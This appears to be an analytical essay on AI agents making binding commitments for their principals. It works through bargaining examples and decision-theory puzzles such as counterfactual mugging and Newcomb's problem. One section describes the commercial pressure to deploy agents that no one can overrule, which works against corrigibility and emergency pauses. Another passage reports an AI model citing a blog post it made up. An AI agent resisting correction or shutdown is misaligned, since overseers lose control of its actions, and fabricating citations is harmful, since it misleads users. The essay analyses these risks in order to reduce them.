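Contracts can instead list the events that release each side, but nobody can foresee them all, and one side may lie about whether an event has happened. With a penalty, the pump maker can withdraw for any reason without having to prove anything. Penalties could also discourage agents from reserving a table at every restaurant in town. An agent could still make several offers at once, but would have to pay to drop the ones it didn't want.

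The penalty can also tempt both sides to wait. If the supplier withdraws first, the pump maker gains 45 in total, because it gets the cheaper motors and collects the penalty of 15. If the pump maker withdraws first, it gains only 15, so waiting is better on average if it thinks the supplier is more than a third likely to withdraw. The supplier may be waiting for the same reason, so the order may stand even though both would be better off without it. Sandholm and Lesser prove that in their model, contracts with penalties can still raise both sides' expected payoffs and allow some deals that neither would accept if withdrawal were impossible.

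A time limit is simpler. The responder in the $3 bargain could make her agent's instructions unchangeable until Friday. A proposer who offers $1 then has no hope of acceptance before Friday. He will wait if the delay costs him less than the $1 he hopes to save, so the limit works only against impatient counterparties. However, it does let the responder correct a mistaken instruction after Friday.

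The pump maker could also put the $5,000 bonus in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays the supplier if the motors arrive early. The supplier then doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour. Escrow is worth $45,000 to the pump maker, compared with $40,500 for an agent whose policy is to pay, which the supplier wrongly expects not to pay one time in ten.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that software can handle such payments only if it has a reliable source of information about the conditions. A delivery scan can show that the motors arrived on Thursday, but not that they work. An agent that misunderstands its user could also lock up money for something the user doesn't want.

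Asking the principal to approve each binding promise avoids that mistake and leaves a record of her consent. But it takes time, and people who receive too many requests may stop reading them. As with the bonus, approval helps only if it comes before the counterparty relies on the promise.

### Rewarding agents that no one can stop

The safety objection to binding commitments is that some are credible only because no human can intervene. If suppliers rushed orders only for companies whose agents nobody could overrule, a company that kept control of its agent would lose $35,500 each time it needed a rush order. The company and its competitors would then have a reason to give up control of their agents and to prove that they had done so. If one of these agents malfunctioned, other people would suffer part of the harm.

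This pressure works against corrigibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its developers or users try to correct it. The paper says corrigibility is plainly desirable today but may come to conflict with the wish to deploy agents autonomously. Commercial rewards for promises that the principal can't revoke would strengthen that conflict. It might also be hard to distinguish an agent that resists correction in order to keep its word from one that resists for a worse reason.

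On 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs worsened a crash that erased about $1 trillion from the American stock market in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that a temporary halt in trading was part of the response, and suggest that regulators could require similar pauses for AI agents. A program irrevocably committed to keep trading would defeat the purpose of such a pause. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches may not work well even on agents without such a commitment, because agents act so fast and some of their actions are irreversible.

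A commitment can bind the principal without binding the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* observes that a promise built into an agent's weights fails if the user shuts the agent down. A contract or deposit still holds after a shutdown. The manager can switch off her agent, retrain it or replace it, and the supplier still gets the $5,000 from escrow. If the promise was a mistake, the company loses a known sum and keeps control of its agent. The supplier also doesn't need to inspect the agent's weights to know whether it will be paid.

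Unlike unstoppable agents, courts can also be selective about which promises they enforce. They will enforce a promise to pay for early delivery but not a promise to post fake reviews, so relying on contracts helps honest traders without making extortion more credible. Automatic blockchain payments go through whether or not a court would enforce the promise behind them.

Deposits are less effective for committing to a refusal, because the person who would receive the money may agree to waive the claim. Suppose the responder in the $3 bargain agrees to pay a friend $1.50 if she ever accepts $1. Accepting would then leave her 50 cents worse off than refusing. But once the proposer has offered $1, the friend gets nothing if she refuses, so the friend would take 50 cents to release her, and she would keep the other 50 cents. The proposer can foresee this, so the contract with the friend fails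 for the same reason as the tough agent's. The bonus in escrow is safer because only the supplier could agree to release it, and the supplier wants the money.

A tough bargainer doesn't necessarily need an unstoppable agent, however. Let r be the chance, in the proposer's opinion, that the principal will overrule her agent and accept an offer of $1:

Proposer's expected gain from offering $1 = 2r

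Proposer's gain from offering $2 = 1

He offers $2 as long as r is below 50%, so the agent can stay credible even if people sometimes intervene. The principal's freedom to accept the $1 herself, or to order a new agent to accept it, raises r. An emergency switch that only stops the agent doesn't raise r, because a stopped agent accepts nothing. A company could therefore let its engineers stop the agent at any time while making it slow or expensive for its managers to change the lowest price the agent may accept. This wouldn't help make an agent's threat to do harm credible, since stopping the agent would also stop the harm.

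These arrangements still don't cover some useful promises, either because they are hard to verify, like full disclosure of cost data, or because they are too small to be worth a deposit. In those cases the counterparty has to rely on the agent and on whoever can overrule it. If the manager wanted on Monday to pay the bonus but orders the agent on Friday to keep the money, a fully correctable agent will keep it.

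## Intent before and after the facts are known

On Monday the manager wanted the bonus paid, and on Friday she wanted it withheld, but her aim on both days was profit for the pump maker. If she gives no order on Friday, her agent has to work out which wish to follow. The instruction "Do what I would want" could refer to her *ex ante intent*, which is what she wants before she knows the relevant facts, or her *ex post intent*, which is what she wants once she knows them.

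### Why the two intents differ

One reason is that tastes change. Suppose a man tells his assistant on Sunday to order no takeaway that week, and on Thursday evening he wants a pizza. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how people commonly give extra weight to pleasures that are close, so a small treat can overtake a larger, later reward as it gets near. Updateless reasoning doesn't help the assistant choose between Sunday's wish and Thursday's, because every decision theory takes the chooser's utilities as given, and the difficulty here is which utilities to use. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, sets such cases aside when he asks whether a decision theory would recommend itself, because no theory should be expected to endorse choices that its follower will later make with different values.

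New information can also make the two intents differ, though it usually doesn't. If a manager asks for a garden party and the forecast then changes to storms, she will want a hall instead. But even before the forecast changed, she presumably wanted a garden if it was dry and a hall if it was wet, so an agent that books the hall follows both intents. The intents conflict when the best policy in advance accepts a worse outcome in one situation to get a better outcome in another, and she then learns that she is in the first situation.

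Finally, the principal may already have received the benefit of being predictable, as with the unpaid bonus. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. Most people would drink it for a million dollars, but by the afternoon the money has either been paid or not, and drinking earns nothing. Someone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention at midnight.

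A person who forms the intention and drinks the toxin still ends up far richer than if the billionaire had never made the offer. But a principal who learns that she is in the situation where following her policy makes her worse off may have gained nothing from having it.

### A coin toss that the principal lost

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). In a version adapted to delegation, an honest stranger can predict perfectly what an agent would do. He tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100 of its principal's money. On heads, he gives the principal $10,000, but only if her agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game when the stranger arrives and says the coin landed tails.

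Policy of paying, before the toss: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

Policy of refusing, before the toss: 0

Paying, once the coin has landed tails: −100

The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. If the stranger predicts payers and refusers equally accurately, paying is the better policy as long as his accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

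A principal who had heard about the game beforehand could have committed herself as Schelling's house buyer did, with a contract to forfeit $1,000 if her agent refused. Nesov rules this out by having the player learn of the game only after the toss.

One commenter on Nesov's post recast the puzzle as a favour between neighbours. A company is selling its last two lottery tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Some readers thought you would owe Bob his $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you will still live next to Bob and may want more such favours. Bob might also have given you the prize whether or not you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. Someone who would repay Bob may therefore still want her agent to refuse the stranger.

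### What an insurance contract adds

Insurance is similar. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year, and its owner insures it for a $400 premium, due on 31 December. There is no fire. On the last day of the year she would be $400 richer if her agent didn't pay, but she probably wouldn't call the insurance a mistake.

In money terms, the stranger's gamble is a much better deal than the insurance. The insurance costs $400 and pays out $300 on average, so the owner buys it only because she especially wants to avoid a large loss. If being a good deal in advance were enough reason to pay the premium, she would have the same reason to pay the stranger.

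But the contract provides other reasons to pay the premium. The insurer can sue for it, so CDT also recommends paying. The owner's signature shows that she accepted the price before she knew whether there would be a fire, so her agent doesn't have to guess her ex ante intent. The insurer also carried a risk for a year because she promised to pay, and many people would consider that a moral reason to keep the promise.

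If the insurer can't sue but insures only people it predicts will pay, the theories disagree as they do about the unpaid bonus, although the owner still chose the deal. A stranger might instead arrive on 31 December and say he had secretly insured the house because he predicted that the owner would pay. She never chose that deal, so an agent that pays him is relying only on its own view of what she would have agreed to.

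### The case for the earlier intent

The argument that a faithful agent should pay the stranger has four premises:

1. A principal who delegates wants a policy that does well across all the situations her agent might meet.
2. Before the toss, a principal who wanted only money would have chosen the policy of paying.
3. Since then she has learned how the coin landed, but her values are the same.
4. Learning that a good gamble has lost is no reason to go back on its terms.

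The third premise is part of the example. The fourth is the most controversial, and the philosopher Edward McClennen's work on *resolute choice* supports it. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even if another act would later suit her preferences better. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier hold that an act is rational if it follows from the most useful way of deliberating, even if that way doesn't always pick the most useful act. Resolute choosers can intend to drink the toxin, so they get the million dollars.

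Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, compares deciding to drink the toxin with a more elaborate way to get the money. Suppose the billionaire would accept, as proof of intention, that you spend the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. A million dollars would be worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks that must be rational too. Many philosophers disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement that drinking the toxin is rational.

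Even if McClennen and Gauthier are right about the toxin, their argument concerns plans someone has actually made. The principal never made a plan about the stranger's coin, so the second premise relies on a plan she would have made, and an agent can be wrong about what that plan would have been.

### The case for the present intent

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. The agent acts for the principal as she is now.
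2. She wants it to use whatever it learns on her behalf.
3. Given what they both now know, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing.
4. It may have been useful to have an agent disposed to pay, but that doesn't make it rational to pay now.

Parfit (2001) defends the idea behind the fourth premise. Gauthier once held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Suppose a woman makes herself ignore all threats so that people will stop threatening her. If someone still threatens to blow them both up unless she complies, and will certainly do it if she doesn't, Gauthier's earlier view implies that she should ignore the threat and die. Parfit finds this unacceptable. The same objection applies, with lower stakes, to an agent that hands over $100 because of a disposition that has already failed to pay off.

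Supporters of present intent still have to explain why people who follow it can foreseeably do badly. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) offers an explanation through a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. She may keep whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden. No single piece determines whether she takes finitely or infinitely many. So if her choice about one piece doesn't influence her later choices, she does better to take each piece she is offered, but taking them all gets her expelled. In Meacham's version, the whole apple is worth 1 to her and expulsion is worth −10, so she ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every piece.

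Arntzenius and colleagues also imagine a separate adviser for each piece. The advisers work in separate cubicles and care only about Eve. Each one reasons that the others' decisions are fixed and that one more piece can only help her, so they all advise her to take their piece. Their combined advice gets her expelled, even though each adviser serves her faithfully. An evidential reasoner who thought the other advisers were like him might advise against his piece, but Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, reject that reasoning.

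They conclude that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, and that she did not choose irrationally. Meacham replies that this is a poor defence of her decision rule, because other rules would have kept her in the Garden without any binding. If she would have been fine with the power to bind herself, that shows only that she would have been fine in a different situation.

An AI agent could give Eve that power, since she could order it in advance to take a thousand pieces and then stop, whatever she said later. Arntzenius and colleagues' view gives her a good reason to issue such an order, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to act as if she had issued one when she hadn't.

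### Promises that still leave the principal ahead

Gauthier's later view lies between the two arguments. He thinks you should keep an assurance if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had given none. The early motors are worth far more to the pump maker than the $5,000 bonus, so it should pay. It should pay even if the supplier would have rushed for $2,000, because nobody could rely on a buyer who backs out whenever an offer proves too generous. But if the pump maker's own customer cancels and early delivery turns out to be worth nothing, paying would leave the company $5,000 worse off than if it had offered no bonus, so Gauthier's test would let it keep the money.

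Paying the stranger fails this test when the coin lands tails, because it leaves the principal $100 worse off than if she had no policy about such games. Under this test, the agent therefore follows her earlier intent when she has already benefited from being predictable, and her present intent when she has only learned that she lost. Many principals would probably agree with that, but it has a drawback.

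Gauthier illustrates the price with two farmers. The first wants help with his harvest and would have to promise help in return. The exchange has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. On average the exchange is worth 6.4, so he would like to make the promise. If he is unlucky, however, the test releases him from it. His neighbour gets 10 if the first farmer repays the help, nothing if he doesn't, and 9 if they make no deal:

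Neighbour's expected value from helping = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The neighbour is better off with no deal, so the first farmer gets 5 instead of an average of 6.4.

To avoid such losses, Gauthier applies the test to whole policies. A farmer who makes many such promises can keep one that turns out badly if he is still better off than with no such policy. Threats almost always need this wider test, because carrying out a failed threat normally leaves the threatener worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier still rules out a threat if having to carry it out once would wipe out everything the policy had gained.

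The wider test can also favour paying the stranger. A principal whose agent always pays would be about $495,000 ahead on average after 100 such tosses, so she could accept each loss as part of a profitable policy. But if Celine's agent pays on tails while another user's copy of the same model collects on heads, the policy benefits users as a group, but Celine loses $100.

In a symmetrical version of the game, the stranger asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays earns its principal $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses earns nothing. Even a principal who judges the agent only by her bank balance afterwards should prefer the agent that pays. CDT still recommends refusing, because the payment doesn't cause the reward. EDT recommends paying if what the agent does after one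 coin result is good evidence of what it would have done after the other.

Gauthier concedes that no rule can make a person's life go best as judged from every moment. No agent can therefore satisfy a principal who wants to avoid every regret.

### From which moment, and with whose beliefs

An agent that follows the earlier intent has to know how far back to look. Meacham describes a rule he calls *cohesive decision theory*, which recommends whatever the chooser would have bound herself to at the start. Unlike resolute choice, it doesn't require her to have made a plan, but it does require a set of starting beliefs. Meacham considers three candidates. One is the first beliefs she ever held, which seem an arbitrary choice. Another is the starting beliefs of an ideal person in her position. The third, which Meacham prefers, is the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence, though philosophers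 disagree about whether those are the same for everyone.

With a principal and an agent, there are two sets of beliefs to choose from. Let h be the chance of heads. Paying is the better policy if:

10,000h > 100(1 − h), that is, if h is above about 1%

Suppose the principal would have assumed that the coin was fair, but her agent had already read that this stranger's coins land heads once in 200 tosses. Paying is the better policy given her beliefs, but it loses about $50 on average given the agent's. Using the agent's information seems right here, since she would have wanted to know about the coin. But if the agent may use everything it knew when she hired it, it should also refuse to pay when it already knew that the coin had landed tails. The agent needs some reason to count evidence about the coin's bias but ignore evidence about how the coin landed.

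Whether the agent should pay also depends on the date from which its choice is judged. Suppose the stranger tosses the coin on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the principal learns the result and hires the agent. The agent should pay if its choice is judged from Monday, before the toss, but refuse if it is judged from the moment of hiring. Monday is a natural choice if the aim is to judge from a time when the gamble was still open, but the agent had no duties to the principal until Wednesday.

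Beliefs about what sorts of predictor exist can also change the answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second stranger, No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first stranger. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of the first stranger:

Policy of paying = 4,950(1 − p)

Policy of refusing = 10,000p

Paying is better if p is below about 33%. No-mega still matters even after the first stranger has turned up, because an updateless agent judges its policy from before it knew which stranger would appear. A better reason to give No-mega less weight is that it seems less likely than a stranger who simply offers the gamble. But that is a belief about which eccentric predictors exist, and few principals have one.

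Some principals were never ignorant of the fact. A company founded in March, for example, had no wishes when a coin was tossed in January. The stranger could also replace the coin with a mathematical question, such as whether a certain digit of pi is even. A principal who has always known that digit never faced a gamble whose outcome she didn't know, although her agent can still calculate what would have been best for someone who didn't know it.

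One can say what such a principal would have wanted in ignorance, but the answer depends on how much of her present knowledge one assumes she lacked. If she had wishes before the toss, the agent can look for evidence of them. If she was around at the time but knew nothing of the game, the agent can still predict how she would have answered a question about it. The new company did not exist then, so the agent has no such answer to predict, and whoever chooses the starting beliefs also decides whether the agent pays.

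### What updateless reasoning leaves open in bargaining

The choice of starting beliefs matters even more when the other side also chooses policies. Return to the commitment race in which the pump maker and the supplier divide $100,000. Suppose each agent can *insist* on $70,000 whatever happens, or *adapt*, which means accepting $30,000 from an agent that insists and splitting evenly with one that adapts. If both insist, neither company earns anything. Let y be the chance, in the pump maker's view, that the supplier's agent adapts. In thousands of dollars:

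Policy of insisting = 70y

Policy of adapting = 50y + 30(1 − y) = 30 + 20y

Insisting is better if the other side is more than 60% likely to adapt. If both sides initially think this likelihood is 80%, each expects $56,000 from insisting and $46,000 from adapting. Two updateless agents with these beliefs both insist and earn nothing. An agent that updated on seeing the other's irrevocable demand would have accepted $30,000.

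Defenders of updateless reasoning reply that a policy can include giving way to a firm demand, and that an agent would have chosen such a policy if it had given enough weight to the chance of meeting another agent that also insists. This is correct, but the agent must choose which facts to respond to before it knows whom it will meet. Giving way to firm demands avoids clashes but rewards anyone who makes such demands. Whether it is worse to risk a clash or to reward demands depends on the agent's starting beliefs, so two agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

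Very intelligent agents may find some way to coordinate, but greater intelligence also helps each side look for ways to get a larger share. Some problems don't become easier as everyone becomes more capable. For example, a Go player who improves doesn't find it any easier to beat an equally improved copy of herself.

As a compromise, an agent can be updateless about what it observes but not about what it works out by thinking. Such an agent would pay when the stranger tossed a coin, but refuse when he used a digit of pi that it had already calculated. It would have no reason to avoid thinking, which removes one motive for committing early. However, it could still lose to a counterparty that committed first. The line between observing and calculating is also sometimes unclear, since an agent may learn a digit of pi by looking it up.

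These difficulties hardly affect the unpaid bonus, where paying is the better policy even if the supplier predicts only slightly better than chance. They matter much more for the split, where the best policy depends on how the other side bargains. If the manager has dealt with the supplier's staff for years, she may have useful beliefs about how they bargain, but she probably has none about how the supplier's new AI agent responds to a firm demand.

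## What people's own choices reveal

An agent that has worked for someone for years has a record of how she behaves, which may include whether she pays bonuses she could withhold, how she responds to threats, and whether she keeps to plans that no longer suit her. If the agent could infer from this record which decision theory she follows, it could apply that theory to cases she has never considered. Researchers have put Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma to thousands of people, and the results suggest that it is easier to predict what people will choose than to explain why they choose it.

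### Polls on Newcomb's problem

*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports a survey of academic philosophers, including 48 specialists in decision theory. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports a 2012 survey of LessWrong's users. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects older results from other groups and adds two new experiments. Where a row doesn't add up to 100%, the remaining respondents gave another answer or none.

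| Who answered | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| LessWrong users, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% |
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| First new experiment | 99 | 85% | 15% |
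| Second new experiment | 92 | 34% | 66% |

The magazine's readers had just read an argument for each side, and they chose to write in, so they weren't a random sample. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* discusses Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein's review of all the polls they could find. Outside philosophy, most polls leaned towards taking one box, and those with the largest samples came closest to an even split.

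Knowing which group a principal belongs to can help an agent guess her answer to Newcomb's problem. Among LessWrong users who chose between one box and two, 90% chose one. Most other facts about a person help much less. For example, philosophers who believe in God lean towards one box and atheists towards two, but the correlation is only 0.125.

Participants in the two new experiments read nearly the same scenario. A game show offers you $1,000, and a machine that has never been wrong in two million predictions has already put $1 million in your bank account if it predicted that you would refuse. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking one box, and 85% of participants refused in the first experiment but only 34% in the second. The second experiment differed in three ways. The scenario had an added sentence explaining that the machine works from information collected before the show, the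 participants came from a different website, and they answered four comprehension questions instead of two. The original two questions covered only cases where the machine was right, while the new ones also covered cases where it was wrong.

The experimenters suspect that the questions mattered most, because thinking about a wrong prediction makes it obvious that your choice can't change whether the money is there. They can't be sure, since they made all three changes at once. They also excluded about 71% of participants in each experiment, mostly for failing checks on attention or understanding. Still, an agent that asked its principal about Newcomb's problem might get either answer, depending on what it had asked her just before.

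The experimenters also asked people to imagine waking up the next day with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes should hope to learn that she took one, because she would then almost certainly be rich. Of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment, only 5 gave that answer. The other 56 chose as CDT recommends but didn't draw the distinction between good news and good choices that its defenders rely on.

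### Choices with real money

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested a version of Newcomb's problem with small real payments. Box A always held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The AI made no actual predictions, and participants heard nothing about its accuracy. In a study of 601 people, 42% to 45% took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box.

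No decision theory recommends giving up the $1 when the device is random, so the 15% who did were probably confused, careless or inclined to gamble. If the same share of people in the AI groups would have taken one box whatever they heard about the predictor, they make up about a third of the one-boxers in those groups. In that case, a single choice of one box is weak evidence that the person was reasoning about the prediction.

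Participants' own beliefs make an evidential explanation harder still. On average they thought the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time. With these prizes, EDT recommends one box only if the accuracy exceeds two thirds:

EU(one box) = 0.62 × 3 = 1.86

EU(two boxes) = 1 + 0.38 × 3 = 2.14

One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so greater faith in the AI doesn't explain their different choices. People more willing to take risks were more likely to take one box, which suggests that some were choosing between a guaranteed dollar and a gamble.

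They explained their choices in different ways. One person reasoned that an accurate AI would reward only someone who committed fully to Box B, an argument that could come from either EDT or FDT. Others expected the AI to think they were cautious, so they took one box to surprise it. But if the AI had predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B was empty and surprising it earned them nothing.

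Naito and Shirado fitted statistical models to the choices. A mixture of causal and evidential reasoning fit best, scoring 713 (lower is better), against 716 for purely evidential reasoning and 729 for purely causal reasoning. They didn't include a model of functional reasoning, and it is hard to see how one could have made different predictions here.

People's choices also depended on who made the prediction. In one hypothetical scenario, an employer made offers only to candidates it predicted would not look elsewhere, and people decided whether to turn down an interview with another employer. Across the scenarios, people made the one-boxing choice, such as turning down the interview, in 27% of cases when an AI made the prediction and 37% when a human expert did, compared with 11% when nobody did. An agent that had watched its principal deal only with people could therefore misjudge how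 she would respond to a machine's prediction.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with the other move known or unknown

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, studied one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, report that participants in that study defected 97% of the time when they learned that the other player had defected, 84% when they learned that the other player had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know what the other player had done.

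This is odd, because someone who would defect after learning either move seems to have no reason to cooperate before learning it. CDT recommends defecting in all three cases if the player cares only about her own payoff. Ordinary kindness doesn't explain the pattern either, since a kind player should be at least as willing to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. EDT can explain it, because cooperating is evidence that a similar person will cooperate, but only while the other person's move is unknown.

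Shafir and Tversky offered a different explanation, which they called *quasi-magical thinking*, where people act as if they could influence the other player without believing that they can. They also thought that uncertainty stops people from working through each possibility. Someone who hasn't asked herself what she would do if the other player cooperated, or if the other player defected, may not notice that defecting leaves her better off either way.

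Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, found a smaller version of the effect among 72 students, who earned about $5 each over 150 rounds against invented opponents. The students defected 80% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 70% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 64% when they didn't know the opponent's choice. Xin and colleagues used the choices and response times to estimate how far each student leaned towards cooperating before starting to deliberate. Shifts in this initial leaning accounted for about a third of the variation that their model explained, and most of the rest came from a weaker preference for defecting during deliberation.

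The effect doesn't always appear. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven sets of results from such games, and in only four did players defect less often when they didn't know the other player's move than when they knew it, whether that move was to cooperate or to defect.

Nasu and Maruyama show that these three percentages can establish little about reasoning. They prove that their model, in which people hold vaguer or firmer expectations about the other player, can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0% and 100%. The model therefore fits Shafir and Tversky's results exactly, but it would have fitted the opposite results just as well.

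### The smoking lesion

A thoughtful person might take one box for at least four reasons. She may treat her choice as evidence, as EDT does, or as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also run, as FDT does. She may want to be cooperative and feel that taking both boxes abuses the predictor's trust. Or she may believe, perhaps without admitting it, that her choice influences what is in the box.

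That last belief need not be strong. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes an argument by the philosopher Dilip Ninan that anyone facing Newcomb's problem should give some small credence to the idea that the choice really affects the boxes. Let c be that credence:

CDT's advantage for one box = 999,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 1,000,000c − 1,000

This is positive when c exceeds 0.1%, so a causal reasoner with a tiny doubt about the set-up takes one box. With Naito and Shirado's prizes, c would have to exceed a third.

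The smoking lesion problem can separate some of these reasons. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 240 feel the urge, and 160 of them have the lesion. Of the other 760, 40 have it. Three quarters of the people with the urge smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody else does. So 120 of the 180 smokers have the lesion (67%), compared with 80 of the 820 non-smokers (10%).

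Someone who enjoys smoking but would give it up to avoid cancer must decide whether to smoke. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, because smoking neither causes the lesion nor shares a decision procedure with it. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because non-smokers are much less likely to have the lesion.

Defenders of EDT reply that her urge to smoke already puts her among the 240 people who feel it. Of the 60 who feel the urge and abstain, 40 have the lesion, which is again 67%, so EDT also recommends smoking. This reply assumes that the lesion affects smoking only through an urge she can notice. If the lesion also weakened people's resolve to abstain, then abstaining would still be evidence that she doesn't have it, even though she feels the urge.

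| Why she took one box | What she does about smoking |
|---|---|
| EDT, using the rates for the whole town | abstains |
| EDT, after taking her urge into account | smokes |
| FDT | smokes |
| A wish to be cooperative | smokes |
| A belief that she influences the box | smokes, unless she thinks she influences the lesion too |

If people abstained in the smoking case, only two explanations would remain, compared with four if they smoked. Ninan argues that people don't agree with what EDT seems to imply in medical cases like this one, so evidential reasoning can't be why they take one box. A 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky is evidence against this. People taking a medical test chose acts that would lead to a favourable diagnosis, such as a strong heart, although the acts couldn't affect their health. But they may have only wanted reassurance, in which case their choices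 would reflect that preference rather than a theory of choice.

### One choice, many explanations

The same difficulty arises in the motor deal. Disclosing cost data always costs the pump maker $10,000 and brings the supplier $30,000. Suppose the manager negotiates in person and discloses. She might be a selfish evidential reasoner who thinks that disclosing makes the supplier 50 percentage points more likely to disclose. Or she might be a causal reasoner who values each dollar of the supplier's profit at half a dollar of her own. In thousands of dollars, the advantage of disclosing is:

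Selfish and evidential: 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5

Generous and causal: 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5

The sums would also match for any other fixed cost and benefit, so an agent couldn't learn which description is right by watching her in a hundred such deals. It could find out by telling her what the supplier had already done, because the generous manager would still disclose and the selfish one would withhold.

That test wouldn't distinguish an evidential reasoner from someone who thinks she influences the other side. In *Magical thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2017) model players who act as if there is some chance that an opponent will match whatever they do. They prove that, if the model is correct, we can work out the chance each player acts on from her choices across many prisoner's dilemmas. They also prove that the model differs from altruism. But they note that evidential reasoning and magical thinking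 are "observationally equivalent" in the games they study.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this problem. Any record of behaviour fits many pairs of preferences and reasoning methods, and choosing the simplest pair doesn't reliably find the right one. In everyday life, people assume that others are roughly like themselves, which rules out bizarre pairs such as hating money and always doing the opposite of what one wants. That assumption is less useful here, because thoughtful people hold each of the rival decision theories.

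Whether a principal reasons causally or evidentially matters once the agent knows something that she doesn't. Suppose she discloses information because she thinks her choice can influence the supplier, and the agent knows that it can't. If she reasons causally, correcting her mistake gives her a reason to withhold. If she reasons evidentially and the two sides really are alike, she has a reason to disclose even after the correction. Her record of past choices would be the same in either case, so the agent can't tell from it which way she reasons.

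### What an agent can carry over

An agent can still learn a lot about familiar cases. If the manager has paid every bonus she promised, her agent can predict that she would pay another of similar size, even without knowing her reasons. But her record helps little when the agent faces a copy of itself. She may have paid out of honesty, to protect the company's reputation, or because she follows policies that look best in advance, and these reasons don't all lead to the same choice about the cost data.

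In 2026 a writer who had never published a view on Newcomb's problem asked three AI models to predict the writer's choice. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an 80% chance of one box and ChatGPT gave 70% to 80%. Both relied on circumstantial evidence, which in Claude's case was the writer's involvement in the community around LessWrong and a link to a discussion of FDT. Gemini also predicted one box, but cited a blog post that it had made up. All three were right, though the prediction was not very difficult, since nine in ten LessWrong users who chose between one box and two had chosen one.

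Claude and Gemini also guessed that the writer followed FDT, though Claude had some doubt. The writer had ruled out CDT but hadn't settled on any theory, and thought that perhaps none proposed so far was workable. The writer did think that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem, pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and, less confidently, pay the stranger who tossed the coin.

An agent working for this writer could act on those verdicts when similar cases came up. But the verdicts fit updateless CDT, updateless EDT and FDT equally well. Updateless CDT recommends withholding the cost data from an exact copy, while the other two recommend disclosing it. The agent would therefore know the writer's three verdicts and still not know whether to share the data.

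## Preference of the principal or standard of rationality

Suppose the pump maker's manager has read about Newcomb's problem, would take both boxes, and tells her agent never to treat its own choice as evidence of what a copy of itself will do. The agent runs on a model that tends to follow FDT, and it would otherwise have disclosed the cost data to a copy. It could treat her instruction as a preference and follow it, as it would if she wanted the motors painted green, or treat it as a mistake and try to correct her, as it would if she had added up an invoice wrongly.

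### The case for correcting her

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes decision theories as theories of instrumental rationality, which concern whether someone's means fit her ends. The manager chooses her own ends, and here she wants profit, but it doesn't seem to be up to her whether withholding the data serves that end.

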